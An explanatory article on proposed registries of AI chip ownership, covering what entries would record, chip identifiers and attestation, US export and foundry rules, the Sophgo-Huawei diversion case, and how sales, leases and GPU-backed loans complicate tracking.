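# National and International Registries of AI Chip Ownership

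## What an AI chip registry is and why it has been proposed

An AI chip registry is a record of each high-end AI chip's owner, holder, location and status, from manufacture to destruction. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for training and running large AI models. Most are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. A developer needs thousands working together to train a leading model. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but a chip is a physical object with a serial number and a price, which the magazine Asterisk put at $10,000 to $40,000 in 2023. Writers on AI policy therefore came to see chips as the part of AI that governments could count, as they already do with cars and nuclear material.

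No complete national or international registry of AI chips appears to exist, though a government could keep one in secret. The nearest public substitute is a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles statistics on AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Chipmakers mostly do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates the total for each type of chip from revenue and company statements, and its data contain no records of individual chips.

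Proposals for a registry appeared in 2023, when Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* called for a directory of chip owners and Asterisk made the case to general readers. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al.) discussed an international registry, *OHGOOD* proposed a body to run one, and the research group Convergence Analysis studied a version for the United States. Four publications from 2025 included registries in larger plans for international control: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*; and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A related 2025 bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, proposed letting the Commerce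 Department verify the ownership and location of exported chips. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) urged states to identify existing chip stockpiles while they still can.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates an ownership and location registry as highly feasible, requiring less than a year of work. Asterisk also described the technical problem as modest and predicted that the main difficulties would be coordination and incentives. After three years of proposals, no registry exists, which suggests that this assessment was right.

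### What one entry records

The table sets out a full entry, with an invented chip as the example.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The number or cryptographic key that tells this chip from every other | Serial number 0417 |
| Model | The product, and so its computing power | Nvidia H100 |
| Owner | The person or company with legal title | A leasing company in Dublin |
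| Holder | Whoever has physical possession | A data-centre operator in Oslo |
| Location | The site where the chip is | The operator's second building |
| Status | In service, in storage, in transit, failed, lost or destroyed | In service |
| Date of last check | When someone last confirmed the entry, and by what means | 3 March 2026, by inspection |

The version in Asterisk records less. It lists a number and an owner for each chip, is updated whenever a chip changes hands, and notes which chips are damaged or retired. Such a record could be accurate on the day of each sale but out of date later. Unless it also showed when each entry was last checked, an official could not tell an entry that an inspector confirmed last month from one that a seller typed in four years ago.

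### Owner, holder, location and user

The table has no field for the user, the person or company whose programs run on the chip. Discussions of "who has the chips" often confuse the user with the owner, the holder or the location, even though in the AI industry knowing one of the four is often not enough to identify the others.

The leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A list of owners would therefore miss two of the companies a regulator would most want to find. A large owner's total also doesn't show how much hardware each user has. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as well as other parts of the company and outside cloud customers.

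Other arrangements split the roles differently. Under Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Customer Owned GPU* scheme, the customer owns the chips and prepares the data centre, while Oracle manages the platform that runs on them. The OECD reports that in South Korea, Naver Cloud oversees 3,056 Nvidia H200 chips, 2,296 of which go to government clusters for universities and research institutes.

The gap matters most across borders. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a company blog post relaying Financial Times reporting, describes a contract worth more than $1.2 billion under which the Chinese company Tencent rents 15,000 Nvidia B200 processors in the Osaka area from a Japanese provider, Datasection. A registry could record every field in the table correctly for those chips without naming Tencent.

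For this reason, *OHGOOD* would record rentals as well as sales. But customers rent chips by the hour, so a field naming the chip's user would change far more often than any other. Sastry and colleagues would handle use separately, by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large jobs.

### What a registry would be for

Much of the American interest in a registry comes from export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and restricts which advanced chips may go to which countries and users. The controls also cover reexports, which move a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change its user or use within one foreign country. A chip can leave the United States lawfully and reach a forbidden buyer two sales later. This is one form of diversion, the movement of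 a chip to a place or user that its licence or declared sale did not allow.

BIS can punish diversion heavily, but detecting it is harder. Civil penalties run to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Senate finding that BIS was badly short of resources and relied on chipmakers' voluntary compliance. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for compelling two foreign organisations to report a transfer between them, though BIS would need to know about such transfers to detect diversion.

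The identifier is the most important part of a registry entry for export enforcement, because an investigator who finds a chip in the wrong country can use it to trace the chip to its last declared holder. The entry also needs to list the holder, the location and all earlier sales. Chips that stay in the United States matter less, unless a domestic buyer might export them.

A government might want to know only how much computing power is in its territory and who holds it. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, partly served this purpose. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required companies to report the existence and location of each large computing cluster and its total computing power. It did not need serial numbers, because the model, quantity, owner and location of chips are enough to calculate a national total. Figures that are off by a few per cent still show which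 companies could train a leading model.

Verifying an international agreement on AI is the most demanding use of a registry, because the state that supplies the entries may have a reason to falsify them. The register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* must record the location, type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects that let many chips work as one machine. The list does not include the owner. A rival government mainly needs to know whether a chip is where it was declared to be and what it could do together with the chips around it, and cares little which company owns it. It also needs assurance about undeclared chips. Barnett notes that even an honest state would have to prove to others that it has no significant untracked stock, which military sites could make difficult.

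How complete a registry must be depends just as much on its purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, though any count of smuggled goods is uncertain. Export controls are meant to stop exactly this smuggling, so a registry used to enforce them fails if it misses those chips. A census of computing power could omit them with little effect, since they are roughly one per cent of a world stock of more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Under a treaty that limits training, the missing chips matter if they could together carry out a forbidden training run. Barnett estimates that a leading model needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, so one per cent of the world's stock would be enough if somebody gathered it in one place.

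### Why chips are thought traceable, and what could change that

The case for tracing chips begins with how few companies make them. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, attributes about 65.5 per cent to Nvidia and the rest to Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Fabrication is even more concentrated. Shavit reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer, which efficient training requires. The Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the 10-nanometre generation and below in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. This concentration would make a secret factory for unregistered chips very hard to equip.

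AI chips also have few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The high price of each chip also makes a registry easier to maintain, since companies that spend this much on equipment have their own reasons to know where it is. Shavit expects data-centre operators to cope well with reporting transfers and receiving occasional inspectors.

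Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes its lead to chips of Google's own design. A company that designs chips for its own data centres need not sell them, so a registry based only on sales records would miss the chips behind Google's lead. To include them, the registry would have to record chips when they are manufactured.

Barnett thinks the favourable conditions may not last. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, lawful sales to many small buyers spread chips widely, and states that expect restrictions may stockpile them. He thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, and that wide dispersal may be irreversible. The five large owners' share is rising, but the number of chips held by others can grow at the same time. If the five hold 71 per cent of 15 million H100 equivalents, others hold more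 than 4 million, over forty times what Barnett's larger training run would need. Some of those other owners are also large and easy to find.

Chip production could also become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, though they expect this to be very hard and slow. If China succeeded, a registry that relied on the cooperation of Nvidia and TSMC would no longer cover every new chip. Barnett's remedy is to control exports of chipmaking equipment, which keeps production concentrated but further strengthens China's incentive to build its own supply chain.

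### Which chips a registry would cover

A covered chip is one powerful enough that a given law or proposal requires its registration. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes defining this class the first step in building a registry. The United States export-control measure of chip power is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

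The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, where "dense" means the chip gains no speed by skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale, so a chip that did twice as many 8-bit operations a second would have the same TPP.

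Small changes in the threshold, measured in total processing performance (TPP), can greatly change which chips must be registered. A threshold of 16,000 would exempt every H100, while one of 4,000 would include any card capable of 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the registry would start to cover private buyers. Asterisk describes gaming chips as similar in power to those that train AI models, but with lower interconnect bandwidth. TPP does not measure interconnect bandwidth, so no TPP threshold can cleanly separate gaming chips from data-centre chips.

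Lowering the performance threshold for registration sharply increases the number of entries. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of every kind. By that estimate, a registry of all high-end chips made that year would have held more than a hundred entries for each data-centre AI chip, most of them about people and companies of no concern to an AI regulator. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer-scale computing, mainly to protect privacy.

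*OHGOOD* sees a case for a lower threshold when it is unclear whether a chip should be registered, because officials can easily remove a chip from the registry later but may never find one that was not recorded. It also points out that chipmakers can design around a fixed threshold, as Nvidia did when it developed the H800 and H20 to stay within American export limits. It proposes combining the type of chip with the quantity bought and facts about the buyer, so that the rule would cover an order for thousands of gaming cards but not the purchase of a single card. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a threshold for whole data centres of one megawatt of power, or about 1,000 H100s.

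Any of these thresholds would soon become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capility falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years. But Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need very large clusters as long as more computing power brings better results. A government that wants to monitor only those models can therefore keep its threshold high. A government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower the threshold every year and register more private buyers each time.

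## Giving each chip an identity and entering it at manufacture

A registry has to begin at the factory to cover chips that their makers never sell. But a chip leaves the first factory unfinished and changes form several times, usually at different companies, before anyone can use it.

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, marks each wafer with a number and tracks it through hundreds of processing steps. The wafer carries dozens of copies of one circuit, called dies, which at first are distinguished only by their position on the wafer. The foundry or a testing firm then touches fine probes to every die to find which ones work. During this test, the equipment can permanently record a die's batch, wafer and coordinates by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. This is the earliest step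 that can give a die its own identity. The foundry, the tester and the designer may all hold the resulting data.

After the wafer is sawn apart, a packaging firm mounts each working die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, and encloses them in a package. Export rules use the term OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) for such firms, although TSMC also packages many of the chips it makes. Tests on the finished package are the first to measure the product's actual speed. An electronics manufacturer then solders the package to a small circuit board to make a module and gives the module the serial number that its owner will see. Eight modules usually go onto one larger board, which a company such as Dell or Supermicro builds into a server with its own serial number. By then, four or five companies may each have a record of part of the chip's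 history, and the designer is best placed to combine those records.

The registry also has to define what counts as one chip. An H100 package contains one processor die, while a package of its successor, the B200, contains two that software treats as a single processor. A server with eight packages therefore holds either eight or sixteen dies. Nvidia has counted both ways. In March 2025 it named a forthcoming rack of 72 packages "NVL144", after the number of dies, and in January 2026 it went back to "NVL72". Two governments reporting honestly on the same building could differ by a factor of two if they used different conventions. The registry could avoid this by recording dies at the foundry and packages at every later stage, with each package's entry listing the dies inside it.

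### Labels, serial numbers and keys

An identifier helps an investigator only if it stays with the chip. The four kinds in use differ greatly in this respect.

| Identifier | Where it sits | How it can come apart from the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | On the casing, heat sink or box | Anyone can peel it off or print another |
| Board serial number | Printed on the module's circuit board and stored in a memory chip there | A technician can rewrite the memory or move the package to another board |
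| Fused number | Inside the die | Nobody can remove it without damaging the die, but anyone who knows the number can repeat it |
| Device key | Inside the die, as a secret number | An attacker would have to extract the secret, which takes specialist skill and equipment |

In a smuggling case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025, workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. Moving a chip package to another board is harder than replacing a label, but Chinese workshops have done it commercially with Nvidia's gaming processors, transferring them to new boards with more memory and leaving the old serial numbers behind on the discarded boards. A registry that relied on board numbers would then still list the chip under its old board and have no entry for the new one.

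The fused number survives both tricks. But an official usually learns it from software on the holder's server, and the holder may control that software. A dishonest holder could note a chip's fused number, sell the chip and keep reporting the number for years. An inspector with trusted equipment could catch this by powering up the chip and reading the number directly, but that requires a visit.

### How a chip proves which one it is

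A device key removes the need to trust what the holder's software reports. It is one of a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the chip and a public key that can be given to anyone. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce one. The procedure, called attestation, works as follows.

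1. During manufacture, the maker puts a unique private key into the chip's fuses and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The registry stores that certificate in the chip's entry.
3. When an official wants to check the entry, the registry sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the random number, together with measurements of the low-level software it is running, and returns the result. (In practice it often signs with a second key, which the device key vouches for.)
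5. The registry checks the signature against the certificate, checks that the certificate really came from the maker, and checks that the maker has not since revoked it.

The holder cannot reuse an old signature because the random number is new. One chip also cannot sign for two entries, because each entry has its own key. A holder who declares 1,000 chips but has kept 900 can therefore produce only 900 valid signatures.

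A valid signature shows that the registered chip was working and could receive messages. It does not show where the chip was, because the holder can forward the random number to a chip in another country and pass the answer back. It also does not identify the chip's owner. A missing signature is harder to interpret, since the chip may be switched off, broken, in a crate or held by a smuggler.

Nvidia introduced attestation of this kind with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and reached customers in 2022. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, also supports it, and Nvidia has announced it for Rubin, the next generation. The A100, from the older Ampere generation, has serial numbers but no generally available equivalent. Nvidia built the feature so that cloud customers could run confidential work on rented machines. A registry that reused it would depend on trust in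 the maker, because whoever controls Nvidia's signing key could certify keys for chips that do not exist, and a factory could make chips with no certificate. A government checking its own country's companies might accept this, but a rival government probably would not without some independent check on the factory.

### Counting dies at the factory

The most direct such check compares what went into the factory with what came out. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large dies, and the yield, the share of dies that work, is 70 per cent. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any company.

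1,000 wafers × 60 dies = 60,000 candidate dies

60,000 × 70% = 42,000 dies entered in the registry

60,000 − 42,000 = 18,000 rejects to explain

The explanation matters because a rejected die may still be usable. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks switched on, so that a die with a few faults can still be sold as an H100. A die with too many faults for the best model may still work in a slower one. The foundry would have to show which rejects it destroyed, which it kept for engineering work and which went into lesser products.

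Now suppose that the true yield was 71 per cent and the foundry reported 70. It made 42,600 working dies, entered 42,000 and left 600 among the supposed rejects. An outsider could not detect this from the totals, because real yields can easily vary by a percentage point between batches. With one die per package, the foundry would have 600 unregistered chips, enough to fill 75 servers but far fewer than the 10,000 chips in the smaller of Barnett's two training runs. To hide 10,000 at the same rate, it would have to process almost 17,000 wafers and misreport every batch.

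Officials could narrow the gap by asking for the test result of each die position instead of a total, and by retesting a random sample of the rejects. Hidden dies also need other parts to become finished chips. An H100 uses five working stacks of HBM, so 600 dies would need 3,000 stacks, and almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tracking critical components and equipment as well as chips, which would give officials a second set of figures from companies that have no role in preparing the foundry's accounts.

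Dies need a separate count at packaging. If the packaging firm spoils 3 per cent of the 42,000 good dies (again an assumption), it ships 40,740 packages and must account for the other 1,260 dies. When dies move between two companies, possibly in two countries, both companies need matching records, or each can blame the other for a shortage.

### The dies that Sophgo ordered

The arithmetic above covers a factory that lies about how many chips it makes, but the best-known failure so far required no such lie. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020 when the United States tightened its export rules. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to study how they were made, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC matched the die to an order from another Chinese designer, Sophgo,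 and stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported from government sources that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million dies had been made to the matching design and thought they had probably gone to Huawei. Neither figure comes from published TSMC records, so the evidence supports only a rough range of 2 to 3 million dies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies in each package, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs.

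At the example's 42 good dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take about 48,000 wafers. Misreporting the yield by one percentage point over that many wafers would hide fewer than 30,000 dies. Using a false customer therefore got Huawei about seventy times as many dies as misreporting the yield would have, and it required no tampering at the factory. A registry could have recorded the correct serial number, factory and date for every one of those dies and still have named Sophgo as the owner.

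A number fused into each chip and listed in a public or shared registry might have shortened the investigation by identifying Sophgo at once. Without one, TechInsights had to open a processor and study the silicon, and TSMC then had to work out whose order it was. But even with a registry, somebody would still have needed to obtain and examine a Huawei processor, and by then most of the dies may already have changed hands. Preventing the transfer depended on identifying the real customer before the first wafer went into production.

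### What US rules require of foundries and packaging firms

Three months after the discovery, the United States made foundries responsible for more of that work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the same weakness without naming Sophgo, and says the risk of a designer misrepresenting its chips "is not hypothetical". On the day it took effect, the United States added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Fourteen of the companies were Chinese and two were in Singapore. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* quotes the official reasons, which include a risk of diversion to Huawei.

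Foundries had previously treated the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a sign that a product was likely to need a licence. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a different firm package it into a more powerful product. The foundry's contract might forbid it to study the design, and a chip's speed is hard to determine even from the design file. BIS therefore based the new rule on two facts that are easier to verify: the generation of manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which it can confirm with the packaging firm.

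The rule presumes that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry or packaging firm can overcome this presumption if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized" and vouches for its performance. Otherwise, a foundry that does its own packaging outside the restricted countries, or an approved packaging firm, can confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The limit applies to the whole package because of the trick with the undersized die. A package containing two dies of 20 billion transistors each would exceed the 30 billion limit, even though each die is below it.

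Approved designers are companies on a government list. The first version named 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, and a parallel list named 24 packaging firms. A committee of several agencies decides who joins, based partly on a company's export record and any doubts about its ownership. Authorized designers have had less scrutiny. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (a group that includes China), and agree to let the foundry report on them. Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, designers were to keep it only if they had a pending application for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

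The foundry's reports on authorized designers are the closest thing in US law to registering chips at manufacture. Every quarter, the foundry must send BIS the designer's name and address, a completed vetting form, and the product names, model numbers where known, and quantities sold. The form includes questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If a "yes" answer remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate before it ships.

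These reports are far from a complete factory census, though. They give quantities by product but don't identify individual chips or account for rejects, and they leave out approved designers altogether. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the computing power sold, therefore do not appear. That is sensible if the aim is to watch little-known customers, and BIS kept the power to demand reports on approved companies that give cause for concern. But a registry built from these reports would start with the chips that matter least to a national total.

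In November 2026 the government narrowed the ways around the presumption through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that deals mainly with foreign data centres and exports to particular countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), with public comments open until January 2027.

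The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the fullest account of the factory provisions. A chip designer can no longer use the two routes based on counting transistors if it or its ultimate parent is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, or any of three groups of countries that American rules treat as higher-risk. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized itself. A separate new provision requires a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip to any destination if the chip was made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

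Some of those affected have no connection with China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized, so any without approved status face immediate disruption. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checked them, and that the delay affected processors for phones and cars. The 16/14-nanometre presumption, which the article presents as new, dates from January 2025. The new part is that a low transistor count is no longer enough for designers in the listed countries.

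An order like Sophgo's would now need a licence, because a Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorized and, since November, a foundry can no longer clear such a designer's chips by counting transistors. The next front company need not be Chinese, however. 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean Electronic Times, describes the rules' purpose as blocking Chinese firms that obtain chips through paper companies in third countries. The test of the ultimate parent catches a paper company whose Chinese owner can be found. It is much weaker against a genuine designer in an allied country that has secretly agreed to order on somebody else's behalf, because there is no parent to find. The vetting form might expose that designer through its prices or delivery address. A registry would face the same problem at the same point, with little better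 information.

### Chips already in use

New factory rules don't cover chips that have already left the factory. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, that many lacked the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. The number of AI chips in use has grown greatly since then. Chips from the Hopper generation onwards carry device keys, which helps a registry, but each year without enrolment still leaves more chips to find.

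Late enrolment would probably begin with the makers' shipping records, which should show how many modules of each model they sold, to whom, and under what serial numbers. Owners would then declare their chips by a deadline. A large cloud company could do this mostly by running software that reads the serial numbers from its servers. Newer Nvidia chips could confirm their entries by signing a random number. For an A100, an inspector would have to compare the label, the board number and the number stored in the chip, and might add a seal that shows if anyone has moved the package to another board. Google and other companies that make chips for themselves would have to supply equivalent records from their own production.

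Honest owners of a few old chips have little reason to enrol them. A government could give them one by making enrolment a condition of resale, or by asking makers to reserve repairs and software updates for enrolled chips. Neither measure would persuade smugglers to enrol their chips, and withholding updates might lead some ordinary owners to hide theirs too.

Even full cooperation would recover only part of a chip's past. The maker knows the first buyer and the new entry records the present holder, but the sales in between may have left no record, particularly if a reseller has closed. Nobody can now establish where an older chip was in 2023 or, in most cases, what it was running. The totals have a similar gap. If a maker shipped 50,000 modules of one model and owners enrol 46,000, the other 4,000 may be burned out, scrapped, stored in a warehouse or in use in a country that was not supposed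 to have them. The register would not show which, so a cautious official would have to treat all 4,000 as usable. According to Shavit, untracked chips like these set a minimum size for the training runs a treaty can verify, since any run small enough to fit on them could go undetected.

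## Recording sales, leases and moves

New chips will develop the same gaps in their histories unless the registry also records later sales, leases and moves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes locating each chip once and monitoring it from then on. Under this approach, a single unrecorded sale can make the registry lose track of a chip that was carefully recorded at manufacture.

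In a hypothetical example, a chip maker sells 1,024 H100 GPUs, worth about $30 million at an assumed $30,000 each, to a server builder. The builder installs them in 128 servers, eight to a server, and sells the servers to a distributor, which sells them to a cloud company. The cloud company borrows against the servers and rents them to a tenant.

### The transfer procedure

Each sale in that chain would go through five steps.

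1. The seller declares the sale, listing every chip's identifier, the buyer, the destination and the intended use.
2. The registry screens the buyer. Officials or software check that the buyer has an account, that its controlling owners are known, and that none of them is on a sanctions or export-control list. The seller may not ship until the buyer passes.
3. The seller ships the chips, and the registry marks them as in transit. The seller remains answerable for them.
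4. The buyer checks the delivery and confirms the identifiers it has received.
5. The registry compares the two lists. It changes the entry for each chip that appears on both. For any other chip it keeps the old entry and, after a deadline, alerts an official.

Suppose the distributor declares 1,024 GPUs and the cloud company confirms 1,016, leaving one eight-GPU server missing. The registry transfers 1,016 entries and keeps the other eight in the distributor's name until somebody explains the difference, which may just be a late delivery.

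If the seller alone had to report, the registry would list the cloud company as the owner of all 1,024 GPUs, and the eight missing ones could be anywhere. A dishonest distributor could also name a real hospital as the buyer of servers it had sent elsewhere, without the hospital ever finding out.

Seller-only reporting is easier to introduce, however. Convergence Analysis found that registration at manufacture would need compliance from only two or three American vendors, whereas reporting every later transfer would need it from companies all over the world. To reach those companies, the United States would have to expand its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. It could then threaten to cut off companies that did not report. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object strongly.

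A government could therefore start with sellers and add buyers in its own territory, whom it can compel to confirm sales. The extra work would be small for large orders, which buyers count anyway. A buyer's confirmation does not help if both companies agree to lie.

### The OHGOOD proposal

OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, is a proposed international non-profit body that would run such a procedure. Chip makers' computers would automatically send it each new chip's identifier and specifications. When a chip was sold, the buyer would have to confirm the transfer, and preferably the seller would too. The proposal gives priority to the buyer's confirmation because a buyer can prove possession by having the chip sign a message, while a seller cannot prove that it no longer has the chip. OHGOOD would check each company's identity when the company opened an account,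 rather than at every sale. Companies would report transfers within about seven days.

Rentals would count as temporary transfers. The tenant would authorise its cloud provider to record rentals on the tenant's account. The provider would again have seven days from the start of a rental to record it, and would add the end date once it was known. Chips sold in small numbers to low-risk buyers could leave the register, which would keep a reference such as the retailer's order number. If a high-risk company later bought those chips, it would have to register them again.

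This design would be hard to follow in ordinary sales, because distributors rarely unpack servers. The proposal accepts that resellers probably cannot install every chip to obtain its signature. In practice, the distributor would scan the barcodes on 128 boxes, and the registry would infer the 1,024 GPUs from the builder's list of what each box contains. If a thief had taken two GPUs at the builder's loading dock, the distributor would unknowingly confirm receiving them. No one would discover the shortage until the cloud company switched on the servers, and by then the builder, the distributor and the carrier could all blame one another.

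The seven-day limit also needs a starting point. Depending on the contract, ownership may pass at the factory gate, on payment or on delivery. A distributor may own the servers for only two days, so reports of its purchase and resale could arrive in the wrong order. Each report would need to give separate dates for the change of ownership and the change of possession.

OHGOOD's procedure is least suited to hourly rental. If the cloud company rented each of its 1,024 GPUs to a different customer every hour, it would create 1,024 × 24 × 7 = 172,032 rentals in a week. The company's software may also move a customer's work from one GPU to another, so recording the GPUs' identifiers would be of little use. A total of GPU-hours for each customer would be more useful. The procedure works much better when one tenant reserves a whole cluster for years.

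The proposal also includes a deposit to encourage reporting. The chip maker might pay 5 per cent of a chip's cost, which the registry would return to the current owner in five yearly instalments. In the example, this comes to about $1.5 million, or $300 per GPU per year. This might persuade a careless owner to keep its entries up to date, but a smuggler would hardly notice the loss. The last registered owner could also keep collecting the money for chips it had secretly sold, unless somebody checked.

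### The entry after each step

The table follows the 1,024 GPUs through the chain and adds a field for the user.

| Event | Owner | Holder | Location | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker registers the GPUs | Chip maker | Contract manufacturer | Factory in Taiwan | None |
| The server builder takes delivery | Server builder | Server builder | Factory in Mexico | None |
| The distributor buys the finished servers | Distributor | Server builder | Factory in Mexico | None |
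| The servers leave the factory | Distributor | Freight company | In transit to Ohio | None |
| The cloud company accepts them | Subsidiary of the cloud company | Cloud company | Data centre in Ohio | None |
| The subsidiary borrows against them | Subsidiary, with a lender's claim | Cloud company | Data centre in Ohio | None |
| The tenant starts work | Subsidiary, with a lender's claim | Cloud company | Data centre in Ohio | AI developer |

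The owner and the holder are the same company in only one of the seven rows. The last two changes happen only on paper, so an inspector who visited Ohio before and after the loan would find the same machines in the same racks.

The end of this chain closely resembles real arrangements at CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) concerns a loan that the parent company guarantees for two of its subsidiaries. Dell GPU servers do most of the computing, and the customer is OpenAI. The parent signed the contract with OpenAI in March 2025, and one of the subsidiaries later took it over. A registry that listed the parent as OpenAI's provider would then have needed a correction, even though the provider had changed only on paper.

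### Leases

Data-centre operators increasingly lease their GPUs, according to *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. In an equipment lease, a finance company owns the chips and the operator holds them. A lease can also start without the chips moving. If the cloud company sold its 1,024 GPUs to a bank and leased them back the same afternoon, only the owner field would change.

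The risk comes when the lease ends. The operator may buy the GPUs or return them, and if they go back to a bank that has never seen them, the bank will probably sell them quickly to a dealer. The entry should therefore give the lease's end date and name who must report what happens next. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), which governs a $3.1 billion loan, already defines the "disposition" of property to include leasing it as well as selling it.

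A chip's maker can also become its user this way. Clifford Chance describes how Nvidia invested in the cloud company Lambda, which buys Nvidia's chips and in effect rents some of their capacity back to Nvidia. Nvidia would then appear in those entries as the maker and the user, but not the owner.

### Chips pledged for loans

Loans backed by GPUs have become large. CoreWeave raised $8.5 billion in March 2026 against GPUs and a customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) links the contract to Meta. Lambda has borrowed $926 million against similar collateral, according to BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan B at SOFR plus 300bp*.

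These loans leave public records, but the records are organised by company. An American lender usually protects its claim by filing a form called a UCC-1 financing statement. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the form names the borrower and lender, describes the collateral, and is normally filed in the state where the borrower is legally organised. A filing that covers a Delaware company's GPUs in Ohio would therefore normally be made in Delaware. The description can be as general as "all assets". CoreWeave says the $8.5 billion loan is secured by "substantially all assets" of CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, LLC. From a description that broad, an outsider can learn which company's chips the lenders could seize, but can't identify the individual chips.

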